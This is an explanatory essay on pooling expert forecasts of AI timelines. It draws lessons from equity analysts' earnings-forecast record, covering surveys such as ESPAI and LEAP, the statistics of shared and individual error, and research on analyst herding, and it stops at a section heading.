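# What the record of equity analysts implies for pooling expert forecasts of AI timelines

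## How earnings forecasts and AI forecasts are made and scored

Sell-side analysts work for brokerages and investment banks, where they publish forecasts and recommendations on companies for investors. They have forecast company earnings under their own names for decades, and commercial databases record each forecast with its date. Companies report their actual earnings every few months, so the forecasts can be checked, and few other groups of experts have such a long record. Economists have used it to study whether forecasters copy one another, whether they bias their forecasts to suit their employers, whether disagreement among them is a useful warning, and how informative forecasts are several years ahead.

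People who forecast AI have nothing comparable. A timeline, meaning a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, usually points to a date years or decades off. The best-known timelines come from surveys that merge the answers of hundreds or thousands of experts into a single date. The analysts' record may help in judging such dates because it also involves pooling the forecasts of many well-informed people who read much the same news. How much it helps depends on how each kind of forecast is made and who decides whether it was right.

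### Earnings forecasts

An analyst typically covers perhaps ten to twenty companies in one industry. The analyst reads their accounts, questions their managers, and keeps a spreadsheet model of each company that calculates profit from sales, costs and taxes. The model's final figure is earnings per share (EPS), the profit that belongs to ordinary shareholders divided by the number of shares. A company with a profit of $300 million and 150 million shares has an EPS of $2.00. The analyst sends clients a report with EPS forecasts for the coming quarters and years, usually with a target for the share price and a recommendation to buy, hold or sell.

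Since the 1970s, the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System (I/B/E/S) has gathered analysts' earnings forecasts from brokerages, along with forecasts of sales, cash flow and dividends. It computes a consensus, the mean or median of several analysts' forecasts of the same quantity. *Experts' earning forecasts* (Guedj and Bouchaud, 2018) covers 1,663 American companies and 1,149 from Europe, Britain and Japan between 1987 and 2004. On average, about eleven analysts contributed to the consensus for an American company, and about sixteen for one in the S&P index.

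Analysts may first forecast a company's third-quarter earnings a year or more ahead, then revise when the company gives guidance, a competitor reports, or the price of a raw material jumps. At any moment the consensus mixes fresh forecasts with old ones, so data providers drop those that have gone stale. A few weeks after the quarter ends, the company announces its results. I/B/E/S records earnings on the basis that most analysts used, which commonly leaves out one-off items such as write-downs. The earnings surprise is the gap between that figure and the consensus. Settling even an earnings forecast therefore takes a little judgment. The same analysts then forecast the same company's earnings for the next quarter.

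To score annual EPS forecasts, Guedj and Bouchaud first divide earnings by the share price, which puts all companies on one scale. They define bias as the consensus minus the reported figure, averaged over companies and years, so a positive bias means analysts expected too much. The forecast error is the square root of the mean squared gap, which measures the typical size of the gap in either direction. Dispersion is the standard deviation of the analysts' forecasts around their consensus, so an investor can calculate it on the day the forecasts appear, before the outcome is known. They compute these measures separately for each month before the announcement to show how they change as the horizon (the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome) shrinks from a year to almost nothing.

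### ESPAI: asking the researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) comes from AI Impacts, a small research group. Katja Grace has led four rounds of it, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. The survey went to over 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues, including NeurIPS and ICML. About 15% of those contacted, or 2,778 people, took part. That is normal for a mailing of this size, but a longer mailing list would not correct for any difference in views between those who answered and those who did not. The respondents are experts in AI but, as Grace and colleagues point out, have no known skill at forecasting.

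Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points, then average the curves of all respondents. The headline year is the one in which the average curve reaches 50%. Half the respondents are given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimate how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach each one. The other half are given periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate the chance that the milestone will come within each. The two versions should give the same curve, but for human-level AI the first produced a 50% date 17 years away and the second a date 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

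Their main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A separate group of respondents estimated the date of full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions ask respondents to consider what is feasible rather than what firms will adopt, and to ignore cases where being human is itself the qualification, such as jury service.

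The pooled date for full automation of labor fell about 70 years after the pooled date for HLMI, and earlier rounds showed gaps of more than 60 years, though it is hard to see which occupation could remain once machines can do every task. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and offer several possible causes. Only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who dated full automation had first dated the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named one they thought would be among the last to go, which may have made full automation seem harder. Whatever the cause, everyone who answers a given question sees the same wording, so surveying ten times as many people would not have closed the gap.

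### LEAP: a panel with prizes

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in part to deal with such weaknesses. Its first three waves included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also includes 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, people with top records in earlier scored forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The institute has enough information about the experts it invited to check how respondents differ from invitees. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on risks from AI, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. Murphy and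 colleagues reweight the answers to correct for most of these differences, and report that their headline results hardly change.

Each wave has five or six questions, on which the median expert spent 44 minutes and the median superforecaster 90. The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026), and the tenth from June 16 to July 7 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). The ten waves took about thirteen months.

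Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys whatever they answer, and can win prizes for accuracy on top. For questions about probabilities the institute uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), with low scores best. An 80% forecast of something that happens costs 0.04; a 30% forecast costs 0.49. The rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* expects a penalty of

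$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. For quantities the experts give a median and usually the 25th and 75th percentiles as well, under a rule with the same property. Murphy and colleagues add a warning: if the money goes mainly to the few best scores, it can pay to report something more extreme than one believes, since a cautious forecast seldom wins.

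A prize also needs a resolution, the rule or event that settles whether a forecast was right. Where possible, LEAP uses outside data, such as the scores that the research group Epoch AI publishes for the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. Where no such data exist, the panelists will estimate the true value on the resolution date. Even fairly concrete questions can be hard to resolve. The institute had to discard a question on AI in school lessons because forecasters had read it in opposite ways, although it asked about hours of teaching, which are easier to define than intelligence.

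For artificial general intelligence (AGI) the panel is the judge. In the eighth wave the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does. By its definition AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms the professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks of the job.
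- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

A footnote to the same post uses a different threshold, top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so a reader who uses that definition will have a somewhat different event in mind.

Votes also settle a question from the first wave, which asked panelists to forecast what share of the panel will choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. The experts' average forecast for "rapid" was 23%. Murphy and colleagues' November 2025 paper presents this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question asked about the share of votes. The institute has since changed the wording.

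### Metaculus and the company leaders

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, an online platform where users enter probabilities or ranges of dates, revise them whenever they like, and earn points when a question resolves. The site combines current forecasts into a community prediction that gives newer forecasts more weight. This is a weighted median for yes-or-no questions and, for dates, a weighted average of users' probability distributions, much like ESPAI's. Track records are public, but they are tied to usernames, and some of those belong to AI programs. In August 2026, AI programs held five of the top ten places in the site's summer tournament, as de Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

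Metaculus's long-running question on general AI uses a set of tests instead of judgment. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and reach specified scores on collections of exam questions and programming problems. Such a question is easier to settle than one decided by vote, but settling it depends on someone running the tests.

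The heads of AI companies mostly give their timelines in essays and interviews. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was five to ten years away, possibly at the lower end of that range. These statements rarely include a probability and never include a resolution rule, but that doesn't make them worse forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too early over an 18-month period in which most other groups' forecasts were too late.

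These sources date different events, even where they use the same word:

| Term | What machines must do | Cost | Physical work | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (ESPAI) | Every task, better than human workers | Below human cost | Counts | Nobody named |
| Full automation of labor (ESPAI) | Every occupation, better than human workers | Below human cost | Counts | Nobody named |
| AGI (LEAP) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times human cost | Does not count | Majority of panelists |
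| General AI (Metaculus) | Pass a fixed set of tests | No condition | One test, the model car | Metaculus staff |

AGI under LEAP's definition could arrive while robots still struggle to wire a house, in which case HLMI would remain some way off. Averaging dates from several of these sources combines forecasts of different outcomes.

### Shared error and own error

What pooling can and cannot do is easiest to see with a little algebra. Suppose forecaster *i* gives a date for some event. Then

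$$\text{forecast}_i = \text{outcome} + \text{average bias} + \text{shared error} + \text{own error}_i.$$

Average bias is how far the group's forecasts would be too high or too low, on average, over many similar events. Shared error is what the whole group gets wrong on one particular event, perhaps because of a breakthrough none of them could have known about, or because they all trusted the same trend line. Own error is specific to one forecaster and averages out to zero over many people. The standard deviations σ<sub>shared</sub> and σ<sub>own</sub> measure the typical sizes of the shared and own errors, which are assumed to be independent for simplicity.

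Take the mean of *N* forecasts. Everyone has the same bias and the same shared error, so averaging leaves both where they were. The own errors are sometimes too early and sometimes too late, and partly cancel. Independent errors add in their squares, so *N* of them together have a variance of *N*σ²<sub>own</sub>, and dividing the total by *N* divides that variance by *N*². The mean squared error of the pooled forecast is therefore

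$$\text{bias}^2 + \sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{N}.$$

If there is no bias, and the typical error is 4 years for each forecaster's own part and 6 years for the part they all share, one forecaster is off by √(36 + 16), or about 7.2 years. The mean of ten forecasters is off by √(36 + 1.6), or about 6.1 years, and the mean of a thousand by about 6.0. The first ten forecasters therefore provide nearly all the benefit of averaging. Even an unlimited number would do no better than about 1.44 (52/36) forecasters with the same individual accuracy and independent errors.

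The spread of the thousand answers is only about 4 years, because the shared error shifts them all by the same amount and so doesn't affect the differences between them. The usual standard error of the mean, 4 years divided by the square root of 1,000, is less than seven weeks. It correctly measures how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion of people like its respondents, but it understates how far that opinion may be from the date of the event by a factor of nearly fifty.

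Disagreement could just as well overstate the crowd's error. If each forecaster's own error is 6 years and the shared error is 4, the mean of a thousand forecasts is off by about 4 years, while the forecasts have a spread of 6. The remedy depends on which kind of error is large. Adding respondents reduces only own error. A known, stable bias can be subtracted from the forecast. Shared error can't be corrected in either way, so it calls for a wider range around the same date.

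The model is a simplification. AGI may never happen, in which case its timeline has no date. This is why the institute asks for the probability of AGI before it asks for the year. Also, forecasters who read each other's numbers do not have independent own errors.

### Many outcomes against one

For earnings, a researcher can estimate every term of the model because companies report results repeatedly. The average consensus error over thousands of company-years gives the bias, the variation around that average gives approximately the shared error, and the dispersion of analysts' forecasts gives their own error. Guedj and Bouchaud found that errors for companies in the same sector tend to go together, so there are fewer separate trials than company-years, but still a great many. AGI will arrive at most once, so the survey will have at most one measurable error, and no statistical method can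 separate bias from shared error in a single number.

Repeating a question shows how opinion moves but still leaves only one outcome to check the forecasts against. The institute plans to repeat some LEAP questions every year, and has already repeated one on AI's impact by 2040 after about nine months. Short-dated questions give more outcomes to check. Some of LEAP's resolve within a year or so of being asked, and Murphy and colleagues intend to test whether accuracy on these is associated with particular views about the long run. But the step from forecasting a benchmark score next winter to forecasting AGI in 2050 is much larger than the step from forecasting this quarter's earnings to forecasting next quarter's.

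Analysts are also more accountable for their forecasts than survey respondents are. Each forecast carries the analyst's name, clients and employers can look up the record, and an analyst can lose their job after a run of bad forecasts. ESPAI and LEAP publish pooled answers, so respondents who are wildly wrong aren't publicly embarrassed. ESPAI also doesn't pay respondents for accuracy. LEAP does, but it may not pay a prize for the right year of AGI for decades. Survey respondents may therefore be freer than analysts to say what they think, or they may just be more careless.

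Analysts are paid by firms that do better when share prices rise, and Guedj and Bouchaud list this incentive among the possible reasons that earnings forecasts run too high. AI panels also include people with a stake in the subject. In LEAP, 20 of the 76 industry respondents work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. But these employers don't publish their employees' answers or use them to sell anything, and it is unclear which way an AI company's interests would bias a forecast that nobody can trace to the company.

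## Four views on how to use expert forecasts

The 2023 round of ESPAI forecast a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. A government planner could shift that date to allow for the researchers' past errors, put the question to a new panel under better rules, accept the date as the best summary available, or set it aside and look at trends in the technology itself. Users of earnings forecasts have the same options, and each has defenders in both fields.

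### Adjust the forecasts

If forecasters miss in the same direction year after year, a reader can measure the average miss and subtract it from new forecasts. This corrects the recurring error while keeping whatever the forecasters know.

In *Man versus Machine Learning*, van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023) estimate the bias in equity analysts' forecasts on the day they appear by comparing them with a statistical model's forecasts. They include the analysts' forecasts in the model's inputs because they think analysts gather private information that company accounts and economic data lack.

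In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, written for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Todd adjusts AI forecasts by judgment, discounting each group of experts for its own weakness. Company leaders know most about the next generation of systems, but they also gain from hype, so he expects progress to be slower than they say, though maybe only by a few years. He thinks AI researchers in general have tended to give dates that are too late. Metaculus users seem to him unusually keen on AI, and the superforecasters in a 2022 tournament knew too little about it.

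*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) shows how a biased source can still be useful. It draws on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up their programming. Their answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain over unaided work (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase or about three and a half doublings. Employees probably overestimate the gain, but the ratio would still be twelve if they inflated it by the same proportion in both surveys. The update therefore makes no adjustment for this bias when estimating growth, but it does adjust for a recent model, Claude Mythos, that was above Anthropic's long-run trend. That adjustment lengthens the doubling time from about two months to about three and a half. The method fails if enthusiasm inside the company grew between the two surveys.

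### Change how forecasts are collected

Some people focus on improving how forecasts are collected, because no later calculation can recover what a forecaster knew but left out of the forecast, or fix a question that half the panel misread.

Leigh Drogen founded Estimize, an open platform for earnings forecasts, because he thought sell-side estimates had built-in limitations. According to IR Impact's *Estimize offers new approach to consensus estimates* (2013), he let anyone contribute, including hedge funds and independent investors, and more than 6,000 people did. Drogen valued accuracy but said the companies he spoke to cared most about a truer picture of what the market expected. In 2015 Estimize also began hiding other people's forecasts from users who were forming their own, after an experiment described in *Following the crowd*, from the Mendoza College of Business, favored blind forecasts.

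The Forecasting Research Institute does something similar for AI with its LEAP panel. Murphy and colleagues complain that public debate about AI consists of bold claims and counterclaims that rarely become forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. LEAP's frequent, scored questions are meant to produce such forecasts. The experts also wrote over 460,000 words explaining their forecasts in the first three waves, so a reader can check whether two people gave the same number for the same reasons. If accuracy on near-term questions carries over to distant ones, a panel that has been running for several years will be much more useful than a new one.

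People who want to improve how forecasts are collected disagree on the method. Estimize stops forecasters from seeing one another's numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a 2022 tournament that did nearly the reverse. The institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, partly to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Blind forecasting keeps each person's private information from getting lost in the crowd's opinion. Debate spreads that information, but the forecasts are no longer independent afterwards. A panel could forecast blind, debate, forecast again, and score both rounds.

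### Keep the plain average or median

Researchers who combine forecasts in economics and other fields have long reported that simple averages are hard to beat, and that more complex formulas often do worse on new cases than on those used to build them. Even in finance, with its long record, corrections to analysts' forecasts are open to dispute. In *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025) attribute the trading profits from van Binsbergen and colleagues' model to look-ahead bias, the use of information that nobody had at the time. They also find that simpler models forecast as accurately as that model.

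The difficulty with corrections comes down to the number of past outcomes. The pooled forecast of a very large panel has a mean squared error of *b*² + σ², where *b* is the average bias and σ the standard deviation of the shared error. Now suppose an analyst estimates the bias from the panel's errors on *n* past events and subtracts it. The estimate is itself off by about σ/√*n*, because it averages only *n* noisy errors, so the mean squared error becomes

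$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The correction helps only if the bias is larger than σ/√*n*. With thousands of separate outcomes, σ/√*n* is so small that nearly any bias is worth removing. But with four resolved AI milestones and a shared error of 6 years, σ/√*n* is 3 years, so a true bias of 2 years is better left uncorrected. This also assumes that the bias doesn't change. If past forecasts were on average two years too late and the next ones are two years too early, subtracting the old bias makes the new forecasts four years too early.

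Tom Adamczewski, who reanalyzed the ESPAI data for AI Impacts, is similarly cautious about the pooling formula. His *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) considers a popular alternative to the ordinary average, the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds of *N* forecasters together, takes the *N*th root and converts the result back to a probability. If two people give 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average barely changes, falling to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 1.0%.

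The geometric version therefore gives extreme answers a lot of weight, which is right only if the people who give them have good grounds. It fails in ESPAI because, for nearly any year, many respondents' fitted curves are practically at 0 or 1, and one such curve pulls the pooled answer to 0 or 1. An analyst can cap the extremes to prevent this, but the choice of cap then largely determines the result. Adamczewski considers that too subjective for a headline figure and uses the median.

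He has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He chose the median because it gives the same curve whether one pools the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. He cares much more about showing the spread of opinion than about this choice. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

Adamczewski's results also show a weakness in the case for plain pooling, because someone still has to decide what counts as plain. He combines the survey's questions about all tasks and all occupations, takes medians, and gets a 50% date of 2073. Grace and colleagues' mean for the tasks question alone, also a simple summary of the same survey, gives 2047.

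Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* warns that although forecasters as a whole overshot, they shouldn't update much on a single year of scores. It also points out that two people can expect AGI late for different reasons. One may expect slow progress on benchmarks, while the other may expect fast progress but think that benchmark results are weak evidence of general ability. Disagreement about how well benchmarks measure general ability is a large part of what separates Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, from the start-up Mechanize. A correction learned from benchmark forecasts would be relevant to the AGI date of the person who expects slow benchmark progress, but nearly irrelevant to the other person's.

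### Rely mainly on something else

Expert opinion is only one source of information about the future, and perhaps a poor one for an event with no precedent. In 2013, the economist Eric So used linear regression to forecast earnings from company characteristics, without starting from analysts' forecasts. Todd gives every group of AI experts some weight, but says he mostly prefers to think about AGI "bottom up", from the causes of progress.

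The fullest argument for this approach comes from RAND, an American nonprofit that researches public policy and national security. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review surveys, prediction platforms, trend extrapolation and models based on compute, the processing power used to develop and run AI. They want officials to use the resulting forecasts to structure scenarios. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even though they may disagree about how likely it is. Similarly, an agency could plan for AGI by 2030 among other contingencies without adopting 2030 as its best guess.

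Some people divide experts into camps according to how they think the technology will develop. One camp expects AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s from scaling up current systems. Another thinks it needs new ideas, which could take until the 2050s or later. A third doubts that the economy will change quickly even if the technology does. Averaging these views can produce a plan that suits none of them. For example, the mean of 2030 and 2055 falls in the early 2040s, when neither forecaster expects AGI to arrive.

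Scenarios also help officials judge policies. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different level of investment or a diplomatic agreement.

They rate compute trends, capital investment and the general shift toward earlier dates as robust signals, and specific years as weak ones. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they are. They give three main reasons for caution.

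**Institutional independence.** Sarma and colleagues want forecasting bodies to be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. LEAP settles some of its questions with FrontierMath, so a conflict of interest over the benchmark could affect the scoring of forecasters who have no stake in OpenAI.

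**Calibration.** A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Nobody can show that they are well calibrated on AGI, and a good record on short-term questions may not carry over to it. Sarma and colleagues also see no empirical basis for weighing AI researchers' knowledge of the subject against superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

**Forecasts that influence what they predict.** Forecasts of early AGI can attract money and talent, which may speed its arrival, or provoke regulation that delays it. The semiconductor industry used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as a planning target, and Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. This makes a forecaster's record hard to interpret, since a forecast can be accurate because people acted on it.

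The recommendation closest to equity analysts' work concerns monitoring. If AGI may be only months or a few years away, yearly assessments are too slow, and Sarma and colleagues think forecasting should become more like quantitative finance, in which firms trade on statistical models fed by many streams of data. A group of models would take in compute spending, benchmark results, hiring plans, investment plans and measures of how much AI research AI itself performs, and human analysts would adjust the output for context. Benchmark results can go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues list FrontierMath among the tests on which the best models were still well below expert level in early 2026, but by September Epoch AI had declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

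They also want planners to agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider. If AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or do more than half of AI research, planners should revise any assumption of a long timeline. Yet in a later chapter Sarma and colleagues warn against tripwires that trigger an automatic response, because AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy. That leaves planners committed only to reviewing the plan, which is easier to ignore than a commitment to act.

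They want forecasting to be independent of AI companies, but think the companies are best placed to run the most informative models because the data on automated research is proprietary. They propose that companies keep records in a standard format that they could later share securely with regulators, but the companies would still control what they record. They also treat agreement between surveys, prediction platforms and compute models as stronger evidence because the methods are independent, while conceding elsewhere that forecasters and AI labs share social networks and incentives. The review brings together published work and contains no new data. Language models drafted most of the text and the human authors checked it, but at least one error remains. Its summary describes ESPAI's full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, when the survey question was only about feasibility.

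### Where the views are compatible

Forecasts are collected, pooled, adjusted and then used for planning, and one person can hold a view about each step. The Forecasting Research Institute redesigns how it collects forecasts, then reports medians for most questions. Todd discounts each group of forecasters but gives all of them some weight, then relies mainly on his own analysis of the causes. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and would give more weight to forecasters who do well in them. They call extending those weights to distant questions an open problem.

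The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also combines approaches. It writes detailed scenarios, and its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites readers to forecast the year's benchmark scores, company revenues, uplift and public opinion. The group did the same for 2025 and then compared the forecasts with the results. When scenario writers record near-term forecasts, readers can tell whether events are following the scenario.

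The views conflict when someone has to act on an existing survey. People who favor adjustment would move the 2047 date, while people who favor plain pooling would keep it and report the spread beside it. People who want better collection would treat it as provisional until a better survey replaced it. Sarma and colleagues would plan for several dates, possibly including 2047. Who is right depends on the answers to four questions about the forecasters.

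### What would decide between them

The best way to use expert forecasts depends partly on whether forecasters copy each other. If they do, the best remedy is to collect forecasts blind, before forecasters see each other's answers. Adjusting the published forecasts could also work, but only if the amount of copying is known. Suppose each forecaster sees an earlier consensus of 2040 and publishes a date halfway between it and their own view. If the published dates average 2044, someone pooling the forecasts can work out that the forecasters' own views average 2048. They can't do this without knowing whether forecasters moved halfway or a tenth of the way toward the consensus. If forecasters exaggerate their differences instead, the exaggerations on either side of the consensus may largely cancel, which favors the plain average. If they reach similar answers because they read the same material,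 forecasting blind won't help much, and a method that uses different information has more to offer.

The best way to use forecasts also depends on which way forecasters' interests push them. If the direction is known and steady, and there are enough outcomes to measure the effect, the natural answer is to adjust the forecasts for it. If different groups have opposing interests, a plain average across the groups removes part of the error without anyone having to measure it. The hardest case is a panel whose members all lean the same way by an unknown amount, because neither averaging nor adjustment can remove that bias. This case would favor prizes for accuracy or evidence from outside the panel.

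A third uncertainty is what disagreement among experts measures. Adamczewski's shaded band of opinion is most useful if panels that disagree widely also tend to be far from the truth. A planner could then get most of what a survey can offer from the plain median and its spread. If panels can agree closely and still be badly wrong, the spread has to be widened by a factor estimated from past errors, which is a form of adjustment and requires a track record. Without a track record, scenarios are the better protection, because a planner can include a case that the whole panel considers unlikely. Disagreement may also arise because experts read the question differently, in which case better wording would help more than any of these methods.

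Finally, forecasts many years ahead may or may not carry information. If they do, pooling and adjusting them can help, and the case for scoring forecasters becomes much stronger if those who do well on next year's questions also do better on distant ones. If they carry almost none, refining the average of a thousand guesses about AGI is a waste of effort. That would strengthen Sarma and colleagues' case for scenarios and frequent monitoring, but not the case for every alternative to expert opinion. A trend line extended to 2045 is also a distant forecast, and it depends on the trend continuing uninterrupted.

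## Do equity analysts copy one another?

Economists have looked for copying among equity analysts for more than thirty years and still disagree. Some find that analysts stay too close to the consensus, while others, often with better tests, find that they stray too far from it.

Copying needs a careful definition, because it is sensible to learn from other people's forecasts. Suppose the published forecasts of a company's earnings average $1.00 a share, and an analyst's own research points to $1.20. If the two are equally reliable, the analyst's best estimate is $1.10, and there is nothing dishonest about publishing it. Herding means publishing a forecast closer to the consensus than one's best estimate, such as $1.05, and anti-herding means publishing one further away, such as $1.15. The analyst's estimate has a standard deviation of $0.10, so earnings should land between $1.00 and $1.20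 about two times in three.

### Why an analyst might not publish the best estimate

The oldest explanation of herding is about reputation. In 1990 David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modeled two managers who make investment decisions one after the other and care only about seeming able. Able managers tend to reach the same view, because they are looking at the same truth, while the views of poor managers are mostly noise. Agreement therefore looks like ability, and the second manager follows the first whatever the second manager's own information suggests, as Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013) explain in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*. Brett Trueman applied similar reasoning to analysts in 1994. In that model analysts move toward the consensus to appear skilled, and the weaker ones do it more, according to the review of earlier work by Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008),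 in *Do German security analysts herd?*

*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen 2004; journal version 2006) shows how analysts can be pulled toward the consensus without imitating earlier forecasters. Clients cannot see an analyst's research, but they can infer its result from the forecast. If the consensus is $1.00 and clients believe that analysts publish their best estimates, they will take a forecast of $1.10 as a sign that the research pointed to $1.20. An analyst whose best estimate is $1.10 therefore expects the research to look wrong by 10 cents when the company reports earnings. Publishing $1.05 instead would lead clients to infer that the research pointed to $1.10, which matches the earnings the analyst expects.

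Clients who understand this will stop taking forecasts at face value. In the model's equilibrium, they can tell from a forecast whether the analyst's research was above or below the public view, but not by how much, so the analyst's wish to look accurate makes the forecast less useful. The pull toward the public view disappears if there is no public information. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment, in which participants were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.

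Competition pushes the other way. Imagine a contest in which whoever comes closest to the outcome wins, and winners share the prize. A forecast of 1.10 has the best chance of winning, but many rivals will be near it. Moving a little further from the consensus costs almost nothing in the chance of winning, because the probability curve is flat at its peak, and it noticeably reduces the number of people who would share the prize. Let τ be the precision (one over the variance) of each forecaster's private research and ν the precision of the public information. The honest weight on one's own research is τ/(τ + ν). With a very large number of contestants, the weight in equilibrium is

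$$\frac{\sqrt{\tau^2 + 4\tau\nu} - \tau}{2\nu}.$$

If the two are equally precise, this comes to 0.62 instead of 0.50, and the analyst publishes 1.12 instead of 1.10.

Real analysts face both pressures. Marinovic and colleagues put them into one model and found that forecasters tell the truth only if the pressures balance exactly. If analysts know how good they are, mediocre ones may also exaggerate to look talented, because abler analysts' forecasts lie further from the consensus. Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole argued from this in 1996 that young managers would exaggerate and older ones would become cautious. Other economists have argued that the young would be the cautious ones, because they don't yet know their own ability. Theory allows almost any pattern, so we need data to answer the question.

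### Young analysts and bold forecasts

In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000), Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs after forecasts far from the consensus, even after accounting for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts accordingly stayed closer to the consensus.

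It is good evidence that boldness is risky early in a career. It is weaker evidence of herding, because a beginner probably also knows less, and someone who knows less *should* stay closer to the consensus. Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, worked out how the two get mixed up. Let *h* be the weight that an analyst's research deserves, *k* the weight the analyst actually gives it, and σ<sub>c</sub> the typical error of the consensus. The typical distance between the forecast and the consensus is then

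$$\sigma_c \, \frac{k}{\sqrt{h}}.$$

In the running example, where σ<sub>c</sub> is about 0.14, an honest analyst whose research deserves half the weight will typically publish a forecast 10 cents from the consensus. A weaker analyst whose research deserves a fifth of the weight, but who exaggerates by giving it a quarter, will typically be only 8 cents away. A researcher who judged conformity by distance from the consensus would therefore call the exaggerator more conformist.

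In 2005, Michael Clement and Senyo Tse studied which analysts make bold forecasts. They called a forecast bold if it was above both the analyst's own previous forecast and the consensus, or below both. Analysts with more experience, a better record and a larger employer were more likely to issue bold forecasts, and analysts who covered many industries were less likely to. Bold forecasts were more accurate than the rest.

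Boldness alone is a poor guide to which forecasters to believe, and analysts would not necessarily forecast better if they were bolder. Someone who has just learned something important will often move past both their old figure and the consensus, and will be more accurate because of what they learned. Chen and Jiang found that abler analysts did tend to be further from the consensus, although the correlation was only 0.18. Jonathan Clarke and Ajay Subramanian found the boldest analysts among those with unusually good records and those with unusually bad ones. Owen Lamont found in 2002 that, among economists who forecast the whole economy, the older and better established made more extreme and less accurate forecasts.

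### Errors much larger than the disagreement

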